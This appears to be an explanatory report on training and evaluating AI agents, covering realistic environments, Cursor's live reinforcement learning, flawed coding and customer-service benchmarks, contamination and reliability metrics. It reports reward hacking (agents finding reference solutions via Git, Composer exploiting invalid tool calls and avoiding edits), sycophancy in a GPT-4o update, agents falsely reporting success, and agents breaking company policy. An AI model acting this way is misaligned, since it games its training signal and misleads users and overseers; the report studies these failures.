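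Training can also be stricter than deployment. He and colleagues disabled Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code, and blocked most internet access because their agent had used both to find the reference solutions. This was a sensible defence against reward hacking, but programmers routinely use Git and download packages, so the agent had no practice with tools it would probably have in real work.

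A harness can make a restriction easier for an agent to handle by explaining it. When Tang, Tao and colleagues' harness blocked a Git command for undoing changes, a hook directed the agent to a new tool that restores one file without affecting other edits. The change raised the pass rate during training, although the proposal that included it may have contained other changes.

### Real requests and simulated users

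Cursor built an internal benchmark, CursorBench, from its engineers' real sessions with coding agents. The requests have a median length of 390 characters, compared with 1,185 to 3,055 for the public benchmarks in Cursor's comparison. A typical solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 on SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Multilingual.

In one CursorBench task, an engineer complains that a job reports failure after three attempts even though the second and third succeeded, and asks the agent to check the logs. The logs contain unrelated warnings. The cause is a fault in a build tool that carried an old error from one attempt to the next. Public benchmarks usually describe such problems at greater length. CursorBench may not represent Cursor's customers well, because its requests come from the company's own staff, who know their code and the product.

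Conversations are harder to reproduce than opening requests. Customer-service benchmarks usually have a second language model play the user, as Thinkingbox does with its hotel guest. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, a March 2026 post on Cursor's website, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues call the user the hardest part of the environment to simulate. A training system can copy the agent's computer quite closely, but a model of a person always introduces some error, which the post does not measure.

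Asking extra questions is probably riskier with real guests than with simulated ones. If a simulated guest always answers politely, extra questions don't hurt the agent's results, so training doesn't discourage them. A real guest may give up after the third question or answer a different one. To measure the effect, researchers would need to give the same agent the same tasks with real and simulated guests, then compare the success rates and the kinds of failure.

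### Training in a simulated workplace

If a simulation is realistic enough, skills an agent learns there should carry over to other settings. Mehta, Ritchie and colleagues (2026) tested this in *EnterpriseBench CORECRAFT* with a fictional online shop for computer parts. They work at Surge AI, which sells such environments, so they have a commercial interest in the result.

Corecraft has 23 tools and more than 2,500 records, including customers, orders and warranty policies. Some of its difficulties are typical of real office software. For instance, when GPT-5.2 had to find every November order for a product, the search tool returned its maximum of ten results, the oldest from 18 November. GPT-5.2 treated the list as complete and did not search for orders from earlier in November.

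Mehta and colleagues trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 357 billion parameters, on 1,000 tasks with 16 attempts at each. A language model checked the agent's final response against a list of criteria written by experts, and the reward was the share of criteria that it met. On 150 held-out tasks, the share on which the agent met every criterion rose from 25.4% to 36.8%. The model also improved on tests outside Corecraft:

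| Test | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| BFCL Parallel (several tool calls at once) | 91.0% | 95.5% |
| τ²-Bench Retail (customer service) | 68.7% | 76.1% |
| Toolathlon (long tasks in 32 applications), pass@1 | 18.8% | 25.6% |
| Toolathlon, pass^3 | 9.3% | 17.6% |

The Toolathlon result is the most interesting because its tasks, which include managing servers and marking students' work, have little to do with selling computer parts. The agent solved 19 of the 108 tasks in all three runs, up from 10. This suggests that the model learned some general habits, such as checking its results. The average number of turns per task also rose from 28 to 33, which is consistent with more checking.

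But the study doesn't show that realism caused the improvement. Mehta and colleagues did not train the same model in a simpler environment, and they list that comparison as future work. A thousand varied tasks with detailed scoring might have helped just as much in a less realistic shop. The outside tests are all benchmarks too, so the results show transfer from one artificial setting to others, not to a real workplace.

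### Data that changes after training

People give agents different work as the agents improve. Tasks in the third version of CursorBench involve more than twice as many lines and files as those in the first, and include more data analysis and monitoring of long-running jobs. Training a model on last year's requests would therefore give it little practice with some of the tasks people assign now.

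Companies that use reinforcement learning outside language models often deal with change by retraining on a schedule. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics* (Rawat, March 2026) describes a system that manages stock for Alibaba's online shop Tmall and retrains about every six weeks on the latest 90 days of data. A Facebook system that decides whether to send notifications retrains every day.

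A new policy's actions can also change the data. Rawat demonstrates this with a simulated shop in which customers come to expect discounts they have seen before. The best of six pricing policies was never to offer a discount. Rawat then tried to rank the six policies using only records of past sales.

One standard method produced a ranking that was essentially uncorrelated with the true one (−0.04) when it used records from an experiment that had set discounts at random. Customers had learned from the random discounts to expect a certain level of discount. A shop that never gives discounts would mostly serve customers who expect much smaller ones, and the records barely covered such customers. Using records from seven different past pricing policies raised the correlation to 0.70.

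Something similar could happen with language-model agents. If a new version makes larger edits than the old one, users may check its work less carefully or interrupt it more often, and logs from the old version would contain few examples of either reaction.

### Training on live use

Training on real users' reactions avoids the need to simulate users. Cursor has done this with two products. The simpler one, Tab, predicts and suggests a programmer's next edit. It makes one prediction at a time and calls no tools, so it isn't an agent in the sense used here. But it handles more than 400 million requests a day, and each accepted or rejected suggestion provides a clear training signal.

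Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the user would accept a suggestion with probability p, the expected reward for showing it is

$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

The model therefore does best by showing a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on jumps to other parts of the code.

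The method needs fresh data because the update formula assumes that the suggestions came from the current version of the model. Cursor therefore releases a new version, collects reactions and trains again, a cycle that took one and a half to two hours in September 2025. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), but users saw fewer suggestions they didn't want. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report no problems with the training.

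Composer, Cursor's coding agent, is harder to train this way because a user's opinion of an edit is a less clear signal than a key press. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards, updates the model and checks it on CursorBench and other tests before release. The cycle takes about five hours. In a live comparison with Composer 1.5, the agent's edits were 2.28% more likely to stay in the code, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster. Jackson and colleagues give no margins of error for these results.

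Composer also learned two ways to avoid low rewards. Cursor had been discarding examples that contained an invalid tool call, so the model learned to make one on tasks where it was likely to fail. This accidentally had much the same effect as showing nothing does for Tab, which earns 0 by design. Cursor fixed the problem by counting invalid calls as failures. Later, the model began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it hadn't written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed the trend and changed the reward.

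Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to hide in live training, because real users notice when the agent doesn't do the job. This holds only if the reward reflects what is good for users, and not just what pleases them at the time. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become excessively flattering and agreeable. OpenAI listed a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings among the probable causes, since such ratings can favour agreeable answers. That update was an ordinary model release. A training loop that ran every few hours would let a developer correct such a mistake sooner, but could also spread it to users sooner.

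### Narrow roles in production

Outside language models, companies rarely give a reinforcement learner as much freedom as Composer has. Rawat's review covers recommendations, advertising, deliveries, stock, pricing and industrial control, and leaves out games, robotics and most language-model training. In nearly all the documented cases, the learner controls one small part of an established system:

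| System | What the learner decides | What the rest of the system does |
|---|---|---|
| YouTube recommendations | Which videos to put on a list of candidates | Another model ranks the candidates and builds the page |
| DiDi ride-hailing | How valuable it is to have a driver in a given place later | An existing method assigns drivers to orders every two seconds |
| Meta advertising | The settings of an existing bidding rule | The rule makes the bids, and the neural network stays offline |
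| YouTube video compression | How strongly to compress each frame | The existing encoder does everything else |

Rawat puts the typical gain over the previous system at 1% or 2%. Composer's gains in user satisfaction were only a little larger. These percentages are small partly because the earlier systems were already good, and they can still be worth a lot of money at the scale of YouTube or Meta. Reported gains in simulations and tests on historical data range from tens of percent to more than 100%. Rawat notes that many papers described as "real-world" contain only such results.

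The video compression system used 6.3% less data at the same quality in an offline test, and about 4% less on a portion of YouTube's live traffic. The two figures come from different videos and measurements, so the difference between them is not a reliable estimate of how much performance the system lost in deployment.

Larger gains are possible when the previous system leaves more room for improvement. BCOOLER controlled the cooling of two commercial buildings and cut the cooling plants' energy use by 9% and 13% in live tests of about three months each. It alternated daily with the existing controller, so both ran in similar weather. BCOOLER chose only target settings, such as temperatures, and which equipment to run. It handed control back to the existing controller whenever it predicted that none of its options would keep the building within its comfort and safety limits.

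## Whether a passing benchmark score means acceptable work

The live tests of BCOOLER measured energy use, which the buildings' owners wanted to lower. Developers of language-model agents mostly rely instead on benchmark scores, which can be higher or lower than the share of work a user would accept. The evidence on this difference is best for coding agents, because researchers can compare a benchmark's tests with the original code and ask the code's maintainers whether they would accept an agent's work.

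### From a reported bug to a score

Each task in the coding benchmark SWE-bench comes from a resolved "issue", which is a bug report or feature request, in one of 12 open-source Python projects. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the agent receives the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. The agent edits the code, and the grader then runs two sets of hidden tests. One set fails on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The other set already passed on the old code and is run again to check that the agent hasn't broken anything else. The agent solves the task only if every test passes.

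The hidden tests come from the pull request (the code changes a programmer submitted for review) that fixed the issue. The programmer wrote the tests to check that particular fix, so a different fix that works equally well can fail them, making the score too low. A bad fix can also pass, making the score too high, if its fault lies in something the tests don't cover.

In 2024, OpenAI tried to remove the worst tasks. Three software engineers reviewed each of 1,699 tasks from the benchmark, and OpenAI kept 500 as SWE-bench Verified. Some technical problems remained. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page leaves out 16 of the 500 tasks because they don't run reliably on Epoch AI's systems. This hardly affects the scores. GPT-5 Mini's score is 59.9% with those tasks and would be 59.8% without them.

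### Tests that reject correct code

OpenAI's February 2026 audit covered the 138 tasks that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%). At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked the problems they flagged.

In 49 of these tasks, the tests required details that a correct solution doesn't need. One task was to make Pylint, a tool that checks Python code, include type information in its diagrams. The original fix added a function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests load that function by name. The task description doesn't mention the name, so an agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the description left out. For one task from the mathematics library SymPy, the description covers only one fault,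 but the tests cover three because the original programmer fixed all three at once. Models often fixed the described fault correctly and still failed. The other seven tasks had miscellaneous problems.

The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a model had trouble with, so it is not an estimate for the whole benchmark. The audit found flaws in 82 of the 500 tasks, or about 16%. The remaining 362 tasks are less likely to have tests that reject correct code, because o3 solved them consistently. But some of their tests may still be too easy to pass, and an audit that starts from a model's failures is poorly suited to finding those.

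Flaws in even 16% of tasks matter when scores are high. If no agent could pass the 82 flawed tasks, the maximum score would be 83.6%. The best score at the time of the audit was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so the slowdown may have been due more to the tasks than to the models. Epoch AI, which had earlier estimated an error rate of 5% to 10%, now labels the benchmark "Flawed".

### Answers that models had already seen

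GPT-5.2 nevertheless solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one from the web framework Django, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not explicitly specify. The model's written reasoning included the fact that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. This is contamination, as with the mathematics questions that Qwen could complete from memory.

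To look for more of it, OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about every task in the benchmark. GPT-5 had the answers and 15 turns to vary its questions. When a model appeared to know a lot about a task, a separate judge checked that GPT-5 had not given too much away. All three models could reproduce original fixes or exact details of some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash wrote out a task's description and fix when given only the task's ID, and Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment from the original code word for word.

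These examples are convincing evidence that the models' training data included some of the benchmark material. The effect on scores is unknown because OpenAI doesn't say how many tasks were affected. OpenAI found evidence that models were more likely to solve tasks that had appeared in their training data, because they had learned requirements that the task descriptions omitted. Memorization therefore helps most on the flawed tasks, where skill alone is often not enough. Two equally able models could get different scores because one had learned more about Django's history.

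An agent can also find answers during the test. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) lists such cases from published evaluations. Coding agents read later versions of the code in a project's history, web-browsing agents went to the page that hosts the benchmark's data, and cybersecurity agents found solutions in blog posts. Epoch AI deletes the later history from each task and blocks network access. Those measures stop an agent from looking up the fix, but they can't remove what the model learned in training.

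### The replacement benchmark

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-Bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. Its own probing had found less contamination in SWE-Bench Pro, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word.

OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that the best pass rate had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months by the time OpenAI audited the benchmark's 731 public tasks. An automatic filter flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken, and OpenAI then reviewed those tasks twice. Software agents that could run the code, supervised by a researcher, found 200 broken tasks (27.4%). Engineers, working five to a task, found 249 (34.1%). OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation of the benchmark. These percentages are shares of the whole public set, unlike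 the 59.4% figure for SWE-bench Verified.

A model can still pass some broken tasks. The best model's pass rate of 80.3% means it passed 587 tasks, but by the engineers' count only 482 tasks are sound, so it must have passed at least 105 of the 249 broken ones. By the lower count, it must have passed at least 56 of 200.

Some of those passes probably came from tests that check too little and let an incomplete fix through. The engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, or about 69 tasks, while the agents' review put it at 4.1%, or about 30. Neither figure is large enough to explain all the passes on broken tasks. In the rest, the model may have guessed an unstated requirement, remembered it, or passed a test with a second fault that the main label doesn't show. The rise to 80.3% is therefore hard to interpret. It surely includes real progress, but a model would also have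 gained points by getting better at guessing what the original programmer did.

### Wrong answer keys in a customer-service test

The airline part of τ-bench has only 50 tasks. Princeton's *Benchmark* page for it lists 24 as having known errors in the grading or task description. According to the companion Princeton page for the 26 remaining tasks, some answer keys contain the wrong passenger details. Others require the agent to cancel a flight against the airline's policy, so an agent that follows the policy fails.

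Other checks found similar problems. *SABER* (2025) reports contradictory booking policies in the airline tasks. It also reports shop tasks in which the customer asks to pay "with the credit card" but has several on file. Kirgis and colleagues found errors in 25 of the 50 airline tasks. Nine tasks had an expected answer that conflicted with the policy, eight had ambiguous instructions for the simulated customer, and eight had a database or grading error. The team learned only afterwards that *SABER* had already reported many of these errors.

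Removing the 25 tasks nearly doubled the average pass^5 score of 13 agents, from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that the agents passed the flawed tasks five times in a row only about 1.6% of the time. Part of the increase arose because Kirgis and colleagues started their search with tasks that nearly every agent failed. Removing such tasks raises the average whether or not they are flawed. But they also checked each task by hand, and the agreement with *SABER* makes it unlikely that they simply removed the hard ones.

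The airline tasks can also be too easy to pass. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that an agent that does nothing passes 38% of them. In one task, the customer wants a refund on a ticket that may be non-refundable, and the agent is supposed to look up the ticket and refuse. The verifier only checks that the database hasn't changed, so an agent that never replies also passes. Because it passes the same tasks every time, this idle agent would beat the 20.8% average of the 13 real agents.

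### Code that passes the tests but that maintainers would reject

A code change can pass fair tests and still be unacceptable to the people who maintain the code. Kirgis and colleagues cite a March 2026 finding that maintainers would not merge about half of passing SWE-bench solutions into a project's main code.

The finding comes from an experiment with four active maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified. Two worked on the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one on the documentation tool Sphinx and one on the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 changes written by five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 issues. As in their normal work, they either accepted each change or requested revisions. The researchers did not tell them whether a person or a model had written each change.

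Maintainers also disagree with each other, so the researchers mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged. The four maintainers accepted only 68% of these, so the researchers divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. For example, a model that solved the issue and satisfied the reviewer 34% of the time would get an adjusted rate of 50%.

After this adjustment, the merge rate was about 24 percentage points below the automated score, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Without the adjustment, it was about 35 points below. The standard error excludes the uncertainty in the 68% itself, which is about 7 points for a sample of 47. The reviewers may also have recognised some of the human-written changes, which were already in their projects, and this would make the models look worse by comparison. The gap appeared in all three projects, from 18 points in scikit-learn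 to 43 in pytest, so it doesn't depend on one strict reviewer.

The maintainers rejected some changes that had passed the tests because they had poor style or ignored the project's conventions, some because they broke other code, and some because they did not properly fix the reported problem. The last two are functional faults that the tests missed. Ordinary tests would not catch problems of style, and the issue text rarely mentions them. Contributors are expected to learn the conventions from the surrounding code.

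The main comparison assumed that maintainers would also reject every change that failed the tests. In a small check of 31 such changes, covering 27 issues, the tests had rejected valid work on only one issue. Different samples may explain the apparent conflict with OpenAI's 82 flawed tasks. OpenAI looked at tasks that a strong model kept failing, while the 31 changes came from a pilot and a later check. When a model fails because its code is wrong, the failure doesn't show whether the tests would also have rejected correct code.

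The agents submitted each change once and could not revise it after feedback, though human contributors usually can. The researchers therefore don't conclude that the agents were incapable of writing acceptable code, and they expect that better prompting could fix many of the style problems. Newer models might also do better. The experiment measures how much review and correction a change still needs after it passes the tests and before it can be merged, when agents from 2024 and 2025 write it without feedback.

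### Paid projects judged by people

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses human judgement instead of automatic tests throughout. It contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed, mostly for paying clients, in fields including product design, architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the client's brief and files, and three evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if a majority decides that a reasonable client would accept its work and that the work meets the brief at least as well as the professional's does.

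In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects, or about six of them. Evaluators marked 45.6% of the agents' submissions as poor in quality and 35.7% as incomplete. Failures included an eight-second video for a client who had asked for eight minutes. At about that time, the best scores on SWE-bench Verified were between 75% and 81%. The comparison shows that a coding score predicts little about other work. Because the tasks were also completely different, we can't tell from it how much of the gap came from human judging.

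Scores have since risen quickly. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page listed scores of 41.3% for Fable 5.2, 17.9% for Fable 5.1 and 20.8% for GPT-6 Astra. The 2.5% score is therefore out of date as evidence that agents can't do real freelance work. Fable 5.2 still falls short on more than half of the projects.

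Better models only partly explain the rise to 15.8%. The first agents had a budget of $30 per task, according to Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* leaderboard. The Center for AI Safety later allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a critic, a second agent that inspects the work as a demanding client would and sends it back for revision. The coding agents in the maintainers' experiment had no such feedback, although here it came from a model, not the client.

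Human judging has weaknesses too. Mazeika and colleagues report that evaluators agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliability than it seems, because almost every submission failed. Two people who each accepted 3% of submissions at random would also agree about 94% of the time. Stronger agents will test the evaluators better, since more of their work will be borderline. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement to fall as submissions become more complex.

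Replacing the evaluators with a model would currently be worse. The Center for AI Safety built an automatic judge and adjusted it until its acceptance rate matched the human rate for earlier models. On two newer models, it accepted two to three times as many projects as people did (17.9% against 6.25% for GPT-5.5, and 18.8% against 8.33% for Opus 4.8), though it ranked the models in nearly the right order. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and supplied a realistic picture from an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and untextured, which a judge can notice only by opening the 3D file.

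Scoring work against a list of criteria can also give too favourable an impression. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65% of the available credit on average, but that doesn't mean 65% of the work was usable. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models, including newer versions of both, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

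### Which gaps understate ability

Four different gaps can separate a score from acceptable work, and they don't all push it the same way.

| Gap | Example | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | Tests require a function name that the issue never mentions | Usually understates ability, but loose tests overstate it |
| Leaked answers | A model remembers the original fix | Overstates ability |
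| Missing requirements | Tests ignore a project's coding conventions | Overstates how much of the work is acceptable |
| Unrepresentative tasks | Every task is a Python issue, and the agent gets no feedback | Can err in either direction |

The corrections can be large and can partly cancel out. Suppose an agent passes 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, or 80%, including 31 of the 82 flawed ones. It passes 369 of the other 418, or 88%, so the flawed tasks lowered its score. If maintainers would accept only half of the passing changes, as they did with the older agents, the agent would produce code that a project could use on about 44% of those 418 tasks. Correcting only for the flawed tasks would move the estimate from 80% to 88%, further from 44%.

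Each gap also needs its own remedy. Agents can still pass better tests with memorised answers, and the tests for new private tasks can still miss requirements. Human review catches many missing requirements, but it can't make a set of tasks representative. The Remote Labor Index leaves out work that involves talking to the client or working in a team, as well as back-end programming, which is hard to evaluate on its web platform. A company therefore couldn't use even a perfect score to judge how an agent would perform on much of the company's own work.

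A benchmark can understate an agent's ability if the agent lacks something it would have in real use. Kirgis and colleagues report that adding missing tools often raises scores by more than 10%. Unrealistic test conditions can also hide a weakness. Real customers often argue for exceptions to the rules, but only some of the simulated customers in τ-bench do. Kirgis and colleagues read the records of 13 airline tasks in which the customer was told to push for an exception, and counted how often the agent gave in by granting an improper refund, credit or upgrade. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had similar overall scores, but GPT-4 Turbo was about four times as likely to give in.

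## Whether an agent succeeds every time

Two agents with the same score can also differ in whether they solve the same tasks each time. Suppose both have a pass@1 of 50%. One always solves the same half of the tasks and always fails the rest, while the other has an even chance on every attempt at every task. Over 20 attempts per task, their results look completely different:

| Agent | pass@1 | pass^20 | pass@20 |
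|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the same half | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Has an even chance on every task | 50% | 0.0001% | 99.9999% |

The second agent has about a one-in-a-million chance (0.5^20) of succeeding 20 times in a row, and the same chance of failing 20 times in a row. A company could give the first agent the tasks it solves and send the others to staff, but it could not safely leave the second agent unsupervised on any task. The second agent would be the better choice only for work that the company can check and repeat cheaply, where it would need two attempts per task on average.

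### Twenty attempts at each office task

The Thinkingbox results show how close real models come to each of these patterns. Li and colleagues ran 18 models 20 times on each of their 507 tasks. The tasks are split almost evenly between an online shop, a hotel chain, a car insurer, a bank's internal IT desk and a consulting firm's IT and HR desk. Li and colleagues based them on confidential records of real support work but invented all the people and data. They don't claim that the mix of tasks is typical of office work.

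Every attempt starts from a fresh copy of the same database, but the conversations differ because the agent and the simulated user generate text with some randomness. At the end, the verifier compares a hash of the whole database with a hash of the correct final state. On 30 tasks, a language model also checks the agent's final message, for example for whether it reveals confidential hotel information.

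| Model | pass@1 | Passed at least once | Passed all 20 times | Never passed | Mixed results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 401 tasks | 241 tasks | 106 tasks | 160 tasks |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 462 | 128 | 45 | 334 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 61.9% | 440 | 82 | 67 | 358 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 360 | 231 | 147 | 129 |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 476 | 68 | 31 | 408 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 453 | 38 | 54 | 415 |

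GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 have almost the same pass@1, but Astra is much more like the first imaginary agent. Astra gave the same result every time on three quarters of the tasks, while Kimi-K3 did so on only one fifth. If each agent had 20 tries at a task and someone picked out a successful one, Kimi-K3 would complete 116 more tasks than Astra. If every try had to succeed, Astra would complete 163 more than Kimi-K3.

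An agent with a good overall score can also be weak in one area. Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass@1 overall, but it passed only 50.0% of attempts at the hotel tasks, compared with 68.1% for GPT-5.4. A hotel chain choosing between the two by overall ranking would pick the one with the lower average success on hotel tasks.

Which model is cheapest also depends on the measure. Li and colleagues used token prices to estimate the cost of each model's 10,140 attempts. GPT-5.6-sol was cheapest per successful attempt at $0.127, followed by GPT-5.4 at $0.131 and Astra at $0.291. Per task passed all 20 times, GPT-5.4 was cheapest at $6.80, followed by Astra at $7.45 and GPT-5.6-sol at $9.76. These figures cover the cost of the whole test but leave out the cost of fixing mistakes, which could easily be larger.

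Models perform much more alike on short, self-contained tasks. Li and colleagues also tested eight of them on HumanEval+, a set of 164 small Python exercises. Their pass@1 ranged from 90.7% to 95.2%, compared with 19.3% to 66.5% on the office tasks. GPT-5.4 solved 97.0% of the exercises at least once in five attempts and 88.4% on all five. A company that tested agents only on such exercises would see little of the differences in the table.

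### Two ways to calculate pass^20

Li and colleagues report a pass^20 of 10.93% for Qwen3.8-27B, but 38 of 507 tasks is only 7.5%. The discrepancy comes from the formula. The usual estimate of pass^k, with 20 attempts and k = 20, counts a task only if all 20 attempts passed. Li and colleagues instead raise each task's observed success rate to the twentieth power and average the results:

$$\frac{1}{507}\sum_{i=1}^{507}\left(\frac{c_i}{20}\right)^{20},$$

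where c_i is the number of successes on task i. A task with 19 successes counts as 0.36 of a task, and one with 18 successes counts as 0.12. The reported 10.93% corresponds to about 55 tasks, so the 38 perfect tasks contribute 38 and near misses contribute the other 17.

This formula was chosen because the usual one gives zero for every task with even one failure, which makes weak models hard to tell apart. But the chosen formula overstates dependability. If an agent has a true success rate of 90% on a task, its chance of 20 straight successes is 12%, but this formula gives about 26% on average.

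The same model can therefore have two published scores. The paper gives GPT-5.4 a pass^20 of 30.62%, while Microsoft's earlier post, *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, gives 25.25%. Both counted 128 perfect tasks. The paper's figure for Claude Opus 5, 47.53%, is 241 out of 507, so it seems to come from the strict count. The other formula would give the same figure only if Opus 5 had passed each of its 160 mixed tasks at most 16 times, which is very unlikely because it passed them 12 times each on average.

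The paper highlights that Opus 5 drops from 66.5% pass@1 to 47.5% pass^20, while Kimi-K3 drops from 57.4% to 17.6%. If the strict count is used for both models, Kimi-K3 drops to 13.4%, so the gap between them is larger than in the paper's figures.

### How the attempts failed

Li and colleagues sorted the failed attempts into four types using fixed rules. The shares below are averages over 14 models.

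| Type of failure | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The agent didn't recover from a tool error | 79.9% | An access upgrade failed, but the agent told the bank employee that it had worked |
| The agent never made the required change | 2.9% | The agent found a missing parcel's support ticket but didn't put it on hold, as company policy required |
| The agent left the request unfinished | 7.0% | The agent ended a conversation about a late delivery with "In the meantime?" |
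| The agent made the wrong change | 10.3% | The agent saw that an insurance customer had used both permitted payment extensions and granted a third |

The first figure is less informative than it looks because the rules check for tool errors first, so an attempt with both an unrecovered tool error and a wrong change goes into the first row. Most models also averaged between one and three tool errors per attempt, and the paper prints a successful attempt in which one lookup returned an error. Car insurance had a different pattern, with wrong changes accounting for 29.9% of failures. An agent that handled every error message correctly would still break company rules in cases like the third payment extension.

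Most failures also looked finished. Of 79,853 failed attempts by 12 models, 84.9% ended with a normal closing message. In 80.9%, the agent had also called a tool that changes records, and 67.2% met both conditions and had no explicit error in the last tool response. A verifier that relied on these three signs would wrongly accept about 67% of the failures. The database comparison found wrong values in 77.6% of the failures and unwanted extra changes in 43.3%. Those extra changes might never come up in the conversation, leaving the user little chance of noticing them.

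### Failures that are not the agent's fault

A single failed attempt means a task was not passed all 20 times, so errors outside the agent matter more here than in an average score. Li and colleagues count technical faults, such as a failed request to the model, as failed attempts. In one sample of 9,157 conversations, 63 (0.7%) ended this way. At that rate, a perfect agent would pass all 20 attempts on only about 87% of tasks.

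The simulated user can also spoil an attempt by inventing a fact, which its instructions forbid. To check how well it followed them, Li and colleagues took 1,000 conversations from each of 15 models. The simulated user had replied to the agent in 9,157 of these conversations, with 19,390 replies in all. GPT-5.6-sol and Claude Opus 5 separately judged whether the user's background information or the earlier conversation supported each reply. The two models disagreed on 500 replies and debated these for up to five rounds. They finally flagged 1,227 replies (6.3%) as making an unsupported claim or contradicting the evidence, and left 57 undecided.

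In a smaller check, two human reviewers each examined 60 flagged replies and 60 that the models had approved, without knowing which were which. Both accepted all the approved replies, but one confirmed only 32 of the flags and the other 30. The true rate of invented or contradictory replies may therefore be closer to 3% than 6%. However, a sample of 60 is too small to rule out an error rate of several percent among the other 18,000 approved replies. The audit also treats a reply as supported if it repeats something the simulated user invented earlier.

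The judges flagged 23.9% of the simulated user's replies to GPT-5.2, 10.4% of those to GPT-5.4 and 1.7% of those to Claude Opus 5. In 1,000 conversations each, GPT-5.4 received 53 flagged replies and Opus 5 received 9. The rates may differ because some agents ask for more details that the simulated user doesn't have. Invented facts could explain some of the difference between GPT-5.4's 128 perfect tasks and Opus 5's 241, but the audit didn't test how often they caused failures.

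### Training for repeated success

*ThinkingBox* (Kundu and Milletari, 2026) describes a task in which a traveller wants to change a $1,450 hotel booking from a suite to a cheaper room. Company policy requires a manager's approval first. Qwen3.8-27B made the change without approval in 15 of 20 attempts and told the traveller it was done. After 50 steps of reinforcement learning on tasks outside the benchmark, the model left the booking and its payments alone in all 20 attempts.

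The number of benchmark tasks that the model passed all 20 times rose from 38 to 107, while its pass@1 rose by only nine points. When a success rate is already high, small improvements greatly raise the chance of repeated success. If an agent's success rate on a task rises from 90% to 99%, its chance of 20 straight successes rises from 12% to 82%.

Li and colleagues tested candidate training tasks on the untrained model and kept those it seemed likely to pass between 8% and 90% of the time. This is almost the same range in which a group of eight attempts usually includes both successes and failures. They left out tasks that the model nearly always solved, yet the number of tasks it solved on every attempt almost tripled after training. Ord worried that reaching very high success rates might require practice on tasks an agent already does well. This result suggests that practice on harder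 tasks can produce some of the same improvement.

The evidence comes from one training run, which used the same kind of tools and checks as the test. The simulated user was GPT-5 Chat in training and GPT-5.4-mini in the test, so the agent can't simply have learned the test user's habits. Even after the improvement, the trained model still has fewer than half as many perfect tasks as Astra, although its pass@1 is higher (60.8% against 58.3%).

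### Measuring reliability separately from accuracy

Pass^20 doesn't show how an agent handles a rephrased request or how serious its failures are. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, by Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University, proposes twelve measures that also cover these questions. It groups them under four headings taken from fields such as aviation and nuclear power, where engineers have long had to consider how systems fail as well as how often.

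| Heading | Question | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Does the agent do the same thing each time? | Outcomes, actions and costs over repeated runs |
| Robustness | Does it still work when conditions change? | Accuracy under changed conditions, divided by normal accuracy and capped at 1 |
| Predictability | Does it know when it has probably failed? | The agent's stated confidence, compared with its results |
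| Safety | How often does it break rules, and how serious is this? | A language model reads the full record and grades any violations |

Outcome consistency is the part of the first heading closest to pass^k. If an agent's success rate on task t is p̂_t, and there are T tasks, the formula can be written as

$$C_{\text{out}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\bigl[1 - 4\,\hat{p}_t\,(1-\hat{p}_t)\bigr].$$

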